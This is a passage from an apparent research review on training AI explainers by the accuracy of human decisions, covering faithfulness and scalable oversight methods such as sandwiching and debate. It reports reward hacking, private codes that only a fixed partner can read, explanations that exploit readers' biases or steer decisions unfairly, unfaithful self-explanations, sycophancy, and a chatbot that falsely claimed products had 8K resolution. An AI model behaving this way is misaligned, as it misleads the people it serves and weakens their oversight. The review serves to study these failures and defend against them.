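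In *Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021), the speaker trained with a fixed listener that had already learned from sensible descriptions of coloured shapes. When the speaker had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, its messages led this listener to choose correctly among three new images 94% of the time. Other listeners, trained in the same way on different examples, chose correctly 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of the speaker's tokens came from the vocabulary of the original descriptions. When the speaker had a vocabulary of just 15 tokens, the training listener was correct 90% of the time and the other listeners 80%.

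Freezing the listener therefore did not stop the speaker from using nonsense. The researchers traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. It gave confident answers to nonsense messages when it should have been unsure, and the speaker learned which messages produced which answers.

Training the explainer and recipient together makes the problem worse. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speakers and listeners together to tell two similar pictures apart. A pair that started with no knowledge of English succeeded 98% of the time, but people listening to the same speaker were right only half the time, the level of chance.

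In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, but the models still developed a code. When both models could also adjust how they processed images, the trained listener succeeded 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. The speaker once chose "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures, because the listener had learned to infer something more from the sentence. Checking such captions for fluency and truth would not reveal the code.

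There is less evidence for explanations. The closest case is Treviso and Martins' explainer, whose messages about sentence pairs worked far better for its machine partner than for people. The starkest examples are hypothetical, like the highlighting trick described earlier. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) warns of codes based on word position or punctuation, and *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a comma or a full stop used as a code. The proposed remedy is a rival explainer that tries to produce matching highlights from texts with the opposite label. The rival can find a comma in almost any text, so commas are no longer a useful signal.

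New readers benefited from HD-RL's explanations, so HD-RL did not depend mainly on a private code. Cetin and colleagues found that their explanations also helped a 32-billion-parameter student that was not used to compute the reward. They suggest training the teacher and student together in future, which could make a private code more likely.

### Cues that work only on the test

An explanation that everyone finds clear can still teach a cue that is specific to one dataset. This is a plausible risk for HD-RL, though no experiment has tested it.

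GPT-5.4 wrote all the AI posts from short summaries of human ones, so the AI posts are likely to be vague wherever a summary left out a detail. HD-RL's explanation of the post about building a processor included advice to look for "broad technical references without concrete procedural details". Across all the explainers' explanations of AI-written posts, 10.2% of those that led most readers to the right answer contained phrases about broad framing or requests, compared with 5.5% of the rest.

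Vagueness may be a general sign of AI writing, or it may result from the summarising step. The final 678 posts were new but came from the same process, so testing on them could not show which. The experiment with speeches from Congress shows that the method works on another task, but it trained a separate explainer, so it does not show whether the original one would help with posts from another model or posts that nobody had summarised first.

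Developers can also overfit to a test by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 versions of an explainer that all lead to 60% accuracy, and test each one with 400 decisions. The top score will average about 64.6%, and the apparent gain will disappear when new people try that version.

### Pushing on recipients' biases

An explainer that can tell whether a human wrote a post can exploit readers' habit of associating informality and emotion with human authors. It can choose wording that leads readers to the correct answer even if that wording describes the post poorly, and it earns the same reward as for pointing out a real sign. Nobody has measured how often HD-RL's hints overstate what is in the post.

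Simulated recipients have their own biases. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), language models playing customers volunteer everything relevant at once, tolerate an agent's mistakes and never express real annoyance. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulated customers.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to act as a user, and another was trained on real users' messages. Language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

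Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, this assistant won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one, while the assistant trained with the human-based simulator won 58.1%. The comparisons measured preferences, not effects on decisions, but they show that a large gain with a fixed partner can disappear with people.

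### Steering decisions for someone else

Whoever runs the training also chooses which decision earns the reward. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested what happens when someone makes that choice with hostile intent. People judged incomes, the risk of reoffending, bias in text and toxic language. They saw an AI's recommendation and a score for how much each feature or word supposedly contributed to it.

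1. The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network for each task. The networks predicted people's decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy.
2. They picked a target decision for each case. For incomes, it was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman.
3. They started from random contribution scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the target decision or a limit on attempts ran out. The total still had to favour the AI's actual recommendation.
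4. New people made decisions with either these scores or ones from the standard methods LIME and SHAP.

Everyone received the same AI recommendations, but the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair on three tasks. The gap between groups in false positives widened for incomes and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives widened for bias in text. The result for toxic language was borderline.

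People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong, although the ratings are indirect evidence. Li and Yin also used the method to steer people towards answers more likely to be right, which significantly improved accuracy on three of the four tasks.

Researchers have observed deliberate steering of recipients' decisions, using fairly little data. An insurer could do the same by rewarding explanations that lead handlers to refuse claims. The danger comes from the method of optimising explanations for their effect on decisions, rather than from rewarding correct decisions. None of these experiments shows an explainer steering recipients without being trained to.

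### Several recipients

The obvious defence against one recipient's quirks is to train the speaker with many recipients. Wang and colleagues averaged the judgements of up to 30 separately trained listeners. With the larger groups, the speaker did about as well with new listeners as with its training listeners, and the share of its tokens from the original vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%. Using 30 random variations of a single listener did not help. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) also trained with a varied population of partners, and its speaker did better than the alternatives in 1,000 games with people.

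The benefit depends on the recipients making different mistakes. The selection example shows how much.

| Simulator used to pick the best of eight | Promised gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Average of five, with half the error variance shared | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Average of five, with independent errors | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Perfect simulator | 7.1 | 7.1 |

HD-RL's simulator already averaged five networks, but all five learned from the same decisions and Qwen summaries, so they probably shared many errors.

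*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with an ensemble of unbiased reward models, the result approaches the ideal as the ensemble grows, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the biased target. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examines several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles failed to prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of several evaluators improved at first, but later its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell while its reward kept rising.

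### Retraining the simulator

A simulator that mispredicts how people respond to new kinds of explanation can be retrained on their actual responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining with preference rewards. Overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, but so did the gains. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

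Kirchner and colleagues similarly retrained their verifier repeatedly on new solutions from the sneaky prover. For conversations, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes adjusting the simulated user during training so that it stays close to real users.

Shu and colleagues trained their simulator once. Their final experiment produced 3,779 decisions made with HD-RL's explanations, which are the data needed for a second round of training. But if the posts behind these decisions were used for training, they could not also serve as the final test for the next explainer, so each round uses up test data as well as people's time.

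### Staying close to human explanations

A developer can also limit how far explanations move from what people would write. The blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* reports no experiment, but proposes training a guesser on human explanations, freezing it, and then optimising an explainer for the guesser's accuracy, with a penalty for departing from human explanations.

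Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game gives some idea of how well this might work. The table shows how often people picked the right picture.

| Speaker | People correct |
|---|---|
| Caption writer with no reward training | 78% |
| Reward training, no drift penalty | 62% |
| Reward training with a drift penalty | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer, with training only to choose among 20 captions | 86% |

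The drift penalty helped, but people still did worse than with no reward training. Choosing among captions from an unchanged writer worked much better. But a selector can only offer captions the writer would have produced, and untrained Qwen rarely pointed to the AI-like features that helped HD-RL's readers. HD-RL's own penalty kept it close to untrained Qwen, so it did not test whether staying close to human-written explanations helps.

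### New tests and new people

Testing agents with a different simulator is an easy way to check for overfitting. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. The paper recommends judging simulators partly by how well agents trained with them perform with unfamiliar user models.

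Testing with a different simulator can still overstate how good an assistant is. Suh and colleagues recommend such cross-simulator tests as a practical substitute for testing with people, and in their own tests the role-play-trained assistant did prove weaker than its rival. But with the human-based simulator it still gained 12 points over the untrained assistant, while people showed no preference for it. The models that judged those conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to score well with those judges as well as with the simulated user.

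A final trial with people reveals errors that all the simulators share. It revealed HD-RL's overestimate, and it would also expose a private code, since new readers would not understand it. It cannot detect a cue that works only on one dataset unless it also uses different cases. For HD-RL, a stronger trial would use posts from several models, written without the summarising step, and readers from outside the original website. Developers would have to run it only once, after choosing the explainer, because choosing between versions by their trial results would reintroduce the selection effect.

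## Useful explanations and faithful explanations

Even a well-run final trial measures only whether people decide better with the explanations, not faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the model.

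### Helpful but inaccurate, accurate but unhelpful

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader who knew nothing about Casablanca could use this explanation to answer yes, which the dataset counts as correct. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no, so its first answer probably did not come from a general rule about pork in Morocco.

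For the opposite case, suppose an insurer's AI recommends paying a valid claim for hail damage, but only because the claim form is typed and not handwritten. An accurate explanation would mention the typed form, which gives the handler no reason to pay. The handler might refuse the claim after seeing that the recommendation rests on something irrelevant. An explanation that cited a record of hail at the address would lead to the right decision, even if the AI had never used the record.

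The full list of a model's weights is an extreme case. Chen and colleagues note that it is perfectly faithful but hard for people to interpret.

### The case for each

Usefulness matters most when the recipient has to get the case at hand right. A doctor examining a scan needs evidence about the patient, and can check that evidence against the scan. How the AI arrived at its answer doesn't change whether there is a tumour. If an explanation could mention only what the model used, it would have to leave out better evidence the model had overlooked. HD-RL's hints helped readers without recording how any model had reached a verdict.

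An experiment with language models as recipients supports this view. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) showed models a few solved examples before each new question. The recipient had originally got these examples wrong. On classification tasks, adding explanations to the examples often raised accuracy, and explanations written by a separate model typically helped most. On average, the recipient's own explanations helped more when it wrote them to justify the correct answer than when it wrote them to justify the wrong answer it had given.

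Choosing the self-explanations that scored highest on faithfulness raised accuracy only slightly on average, and sometimes lowered it. However, the two measures of faithfulness often disagreed, so poor measurement may partly explain this result.

Faithfulness matters most when the decision is about the model itself. An insurer considering whether to let its AI settle claims unattended needs to know that the AI relies on whether forms are typed, because a fraudster could exploit this by typing a false claim. Rewarding explanations for decision accuracy could hide the problem, because it would train the explainer to give good reasons whenever the AI was right, and the insurer would conclude that the AI had based its decisions on good reasons.

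In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle. Across the models tested, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction.

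Rewarding explanations that people approve of is a poor way to get faithful ones. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how plausible an explanation seemed to people and how well it let them predict the model's behavior. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) found that training on preferences can make explanations less faithful.

### When a useful explanation has to be faithful

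The two goals align when the recipient's task is to predict what the model will output when its inputs change. An explanation that misstates what determines the model's output then leads to wrong predictions and loses reward. The table applies this test to the two explanations of the hail claim.

| Change to the claim | What the AI recommends | Prediction from "hail record" | Prediction from "typed form" |
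|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hail record | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Make the form handwritten | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Make both changes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Change the claimant's name | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The accurate explanation leads to correct predictions for all four changes, and the inaccurate one for two. If the test included only the last two changes, both explanations would score 100%. A misstatement lowers the reward only when the test includes a change for which the real cause and the stated one lead to different predictions.

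Chen and colleagues call this kind of test counterfactual simulatability. They had a language model write related questions for each explanation, up to ten for a yes-or-no question. People then read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and inferred how the model would answer each related question. They could also say that the explanation did not imply an answer. If $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which it did, the explanation's precision is

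$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=o(x')\big]$$

where $h(x')$ is the answer a person inferred and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. It is higher when the explanation applies to a wider variety of questions.

Precision on yes-or-no questions averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To check the test, the researchers made models justify the wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect explanations that are badly wrong about the model.

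### Limits of the measure

Precision covers only questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can score well. Precision and generality were also uncorrelated, so rewarding one would not ensure the other.

Readers may also need to know the model's factual assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a model that compared weights to explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for the bill. Without knowing this, the reader could predict wrongly even if the explanation is entirely accurate.

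Results depend on how researchers change the questions and who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy at predicting a model's answers by about 31 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. Questions with added background facts were a good test of explanations for the weaker judge, but the stronger judge could already predict most of those answers without an explanation. People also predicted more accurately with explanations.

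Some models don't give the same answer every time, which limits how predictable any explanation can make them. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations produced 36% of the largest possible gain in accuracy. Always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced 78%.

The test is also hard to apply to longer outputs. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that a summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's exact wording. Chen and colleagues suggest having people pick the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. The fakes would have to conflict with the explanation, or people could not tell which output was real.

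### Training explanations to predict behaviour

OPeX, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, trains an explainer on this goal directly. Malladi and Srivastava, in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, used GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters to explain other models' behaviour. They rewarded two things:

- recoverability, which is how well an explanation reproduces the other model's predictions on examples already seen
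- simulatability, which is how well it predicts that model's behaviour on new inputs

OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability. It beat explanations from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, models that write out their reasoning, an earlier explanation model called MaNtLE, and people. In a user study, people anticipated a model's predictions 15% more accurately with explanations from OPeX than with strong alternatives.

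The lower score on new inputs means that some explanations fitted the known examples without capturing the model's general behaviour. OPeX also claims only behavioural faithfulness, meaning that an explanation matches what a model does. An explanation could meet that standard and still be wrong about how the model does it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write more faithful reasoning before answering. In most of their experiments, they added a cue to a question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.

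1. The model answers the question with and without the cue, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answers without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence more accurately. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
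4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

In one test question, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user added that it was probably not a big deal. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, although it gave the opposite answer when the user's opinion was left out. Before training, its reasoning included the user's opinion but not that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, it criticised the woman's behaviour and then stated, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This admission is also useful to someone deciding whether to accept the answer, because it shows that the model was only agreeing with the user.

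Training did not aim to stop the model from following cues. It aimed to make the reasoning show when a cue had changed the answer. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator recognised 12% of such changes before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two rates in one score:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\text{share of changes recognised}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}$$

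Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers barely improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. The trained gpt-oss-120b scored 35 points higher than the untrained model at its best reasoning-effort setting. A large Qwen model scored 25 points higher after training than it did with the best of several prompts, one of which described the test. The recipients were all language models, so the results don't show how much the new reasoning would help people.

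The gains also depended on the kind of cue. In Hase and Potts's tests, the score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

In separate experiments, the changed inputs were varied questions on the same topic, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator given only the original answer also improved, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better reasoning. A model can therefore earn this reward by becoming easier to predict, without giving better explanations.

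### Replacing the recipient with a measurement

Developers can also leave out the recipient and check the explanation against a measurement of the model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's decision. In their illustration, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer from helpfulness to wanting the credit. The reward for an explanation is

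$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the decision and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions it. Half the training cases had influential insertions, so always mentioning the insertion would earn no more than never mentioning it.

In tests with inserted words, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's decision and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for a Llama model and 0.40 for a Qwen model. If a model mentions the insertion about half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means that in about 77% of cases it correctly mentions an insertion that changed its decision or omits one that didn't. The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Those models got better at answering but still left influential insertions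 out of their explanations.

This reward can make explanations less useful. It gives credit only for the insertion, and explanations became shorter. Cheah and colleagues warn that the shorter explanations may omit context people need. Before training began, the researchers determined which insertions were influential, but they did not measure how much the model's decisions changed afterwards.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a model trained on outdated labels can still explain its current behaviour. They trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer, and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour. The behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending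 on the task. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and used measurements from inside the model. In one task, researchers use activation patching, replacing part of a model's internal activity as it completes "Paris is the capital of" with activity recorded for "Rome is the capital of". An explainer has to predict whether the completion changes, and to what. In a second task, which measures behaviour rather than internal activity, the explainer predicts what happens to an answer when researchers remove a hint from the question.

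The explainer learned to reproduce the measured results without any reward, then had to predict new ones. The table shows how often its predictions about Qwen 3 8B were exactly right.

| Explainer | After replacing internal activity | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Part of this advantage may come from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains. In a third task, describing what individual internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, the older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B.

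An explainer trained this way cannot raise its score by exploiting a recipient's biases, because no recipient takes part in the first two tasks. But a claims handler who learns from it which internal activity would change a recommendation still doesn't know whether to pay the claim. Li and colleagues did not test whether their explanations improve anyone's decisions.

### Is successful prediction enough?

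*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that the leakage-adjusted score described earlier is based on the assumption that an explanation is faithful if it makes the model easier to predict. In the hail example, this assumption would fail if every typed form in the test set came with a hail record and every handwritten one came without, because both explanations would then make the AI perfectly predictable.

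More testing helps only with claims from the same source as those tested. Suppose an explanation leads to 60 correct predictions in a row on randomly chosen claims. Developers can then be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of claims from that source. But they can't infer how often it would fail on claims from a new region where typed forms often arrive without a record.

An explanation can also help with prediction without drawing on any special knowledge of the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The figures are shares of the largest possible gain in prediction accuracy.

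| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were significantly better in every family, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Different models may reason in similar ways, so a substitute could still be accurate. Even so, most of the improvement in prediction does not require the explainer to know anything about the model beyond its answer.

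An explanation that supports the model's answer is not necessarily faithful either. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) found that more than 62% of explanations from language models lacked this consistency. Training improved the consistency score by 43% to 292%, but faithfulness by at most 9.7%.

Measuring a model's internal activity can help show whether its explanations are faithful, which prediction accuracy alone cannot establish. Guo, Ruis and colleagues replaced internal activity at many points in their model and measured the effect on both its answers and its explanations. The two effects were closely correlated (0.89), which suggests that the model uses much of the same internal activity to answer and to explain. The correlation was only 0.53 in the version trained without the drift penalty, although that version had still learned to explain the original model fairly well.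 This overlap doesn't guarantee that every stated reason is true, and the researchers do not claim that the model has full access to its own workings.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the decision. An insurer that wants to know which ordinary claims its AI will pay can rely largely on predictive tests, provided the tests cover the claims it expects. Prediction is weaker evidence when inputs may change or when a model might have an incentive to hide its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether explanations that are faithful in ordinary tests would remain faithful when a model has such an incentive. For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's account of itself against direct experiments on the model.

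## When the right answer is unknown or arrives late

Rewarding decision accuracy requires known answers. Shu and colleagues had them because they generated the AI posts themselves. But people need explanations most when nobody can easily tell them the answer, as with an unusual scan or an insurance claim under a clause that no court has interpreted. Developers training for such cases have to accept unreliable labels, train on questions that someone can answer, or find a reward that needs no labels.

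### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose there are two possible answers and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the case and the explanation. A recipient who is right with probability $p$ then matches the label with probability

$$(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

The measured difference between two explanations is therefore $1-2\eta$ times the true difference. The table shows the effect on a true gain of 8 points, assuming accuracy near 50% and the usual 80% power.

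| Wrong labels | Measured gain | Decisions per group | Increase in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 points | 610 | – |
| 10% | 6.4 points | 960 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 4.8 points | 1,700 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 3.2 points | 3,800 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 1.6 points | 15,300 | 25 times |

When recipients are about 90% accurate, a 20% error rate in the labels multiplies the required sample size by about 5.9, because wrong labels shrink the measured difference in accuracy and also make accurate recipients' scores more variable.

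If the reward is the probability of a correct decision, random label errors still leave the better explanation with the higher reward on average. A logarithmic reward like HD-RL's can favor the worse one. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and readers are right with probability $q$, the expected reward is $0.8\log q+0.2\log(1-q)$, which peaks at $q=0.8$. An explanation that led every reader to the right answer would therefore score worse than one that left a fifth of them mistaken. GRPO's rescaling within each case should weaken this effect, but the effect is still a reason to prefer the plain probability when labels are doubtful.

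*When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about experiments on code, logic and mathematics, reports that machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong. The researchers had to improve one dataset's labels considerably and dropped several other datasets because of poor quality.

### Mistakes that labellers and recipients share

Wrong labels do more harm when they contain the same mistakes that recipients tend to make. Suppose the experts who label 100 insurance claims misread one clause and so mislabel 20 of them, and most handlers misread the clause the same way. On those 20 claims, an explanation that reinforces the misreading would earn a higher reward than one that corrects it.

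| Explanation | Truly correct, other 80 claims | Truly correct, 20 misread claims | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the misreading | 64 | 14 | 78% | 70% |
| Reinforces the misreading | 64 | 4 | 68% | 80% |

The reward now favours the worse explanation by 10 points. Collecting more labels from the same experts would only make developers more confident in the wrong ranking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors. They also reanalyse earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from AI assistance.

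A developer can't detect a shared mistake by checking whether labellers agree, because they also agree on claims they all misread. The labels have to come from a source that doesn't share the recipients' beliefs.

### Questions that experts can answer

One source of right answers is people who know more than the recipients. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end.

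In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about exam questions from MMLU, or about long stories from QuALITY that they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
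| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, but the results for each task came from only four people, after the researchers removed a fifth person for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which people overseeing a model on unsolved problems could not do. Even the group answers that participants were most confident in were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions.

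Later studies also separate the non-experts who take part from the experts who check the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had lay judges with opposing beliefs assess 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise directed a coding model, and experts only evaluated the result.

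A decision-accuracy reward could use this design directly, with non-experts as recipients and expert answers as labels. This assumes that the experts are right, and that explanations which help novices with questions experts can answer would also help experts with questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Proofs, tests and later outcomes

A computer can sometimes supply the label. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, and a set of tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs. Neither method needs a person, who may have misconceptions, to judge the answer. But someone has to write the formal statement or the tests, and a program that passes incomplete tests can still fail in actual use. The programming problems in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, come from a dataset whose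 makers had added test cases to catch more wrong programs.

In other fields, developers can wait for an outcome, such as a biopsy result, a loan repayment or a student's grades, that may show which decision was right. Unlike expert labels, such outcomes can expose a mistake that every expert shared. However, the decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. An insurer may discover that it wrongly refused a claim when the customer appeals, but never discover that it wrongly paid one. An explanation that persuaded handlers to pay every claim would then appear to cause no errors.

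Luck also makes outcomes a noisy measure of whether a decision was right, since a patient can do badly after the right treatment. And if outcomes take a year to arrive, developers have probably already replaced the version of the model that wrote the explanations.

### Simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid waiting for the outcome by having a language model simulate it. Their main setting was a shop where a chatbot could see each product's features but customers could not.

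1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model acting as a world model works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. An AI evaluator sees this outcome and chooses the better of two conversations.
4. The chatbot trains on 10,000 such choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on choices made before the outcome was known. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

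| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first. But using the one trained on immediate ratings left them worse off, on average, than buying nothing would have. In one example, that chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

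The method assumes that the chatbot can influence the simulated outcome only through what the customer does. Liang and colleagues argue that, under this assumption, mistakes in the world model don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive anyone. But a mistaken world model still rewards the wrong decisions. If it wrongly predicted that a cheap brand would last ten years, the chatbot would learn to steer customers towards that brand.

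The shop was also an easy case, because a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking people after the consequences are clear. It gives little evidence about simulating consequences that nobody can look up, such as the effects of a new drug.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. A debater earns reward when the judge picks its answer, so training needs no labels. By itself, this rewards persuasion. The opponent is meant to expose false claims, which should make the truth easier to defend than a lie. Prover-verifier games also train against deception, but they need known answers.

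*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
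| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. This used no labels and did not change the models' weights. As the models became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate when they heard debaters, who faced an opponent, but less accurate when they heard consultants, who did not.

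Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges also became more accurate when the debaters were trained by reinforcement from a judge's preferences. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, adds that none of the consultancy versions showed a significant benefit.

In both studies, the judge depended on the debaters for facts. Khan and colleagues also used a tool that verified quotations. Without it, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions where judges had the same information as debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But where judges had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage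 over answering alone, and more persuasive debaters improved accuracy only slightly.

### Training with debate

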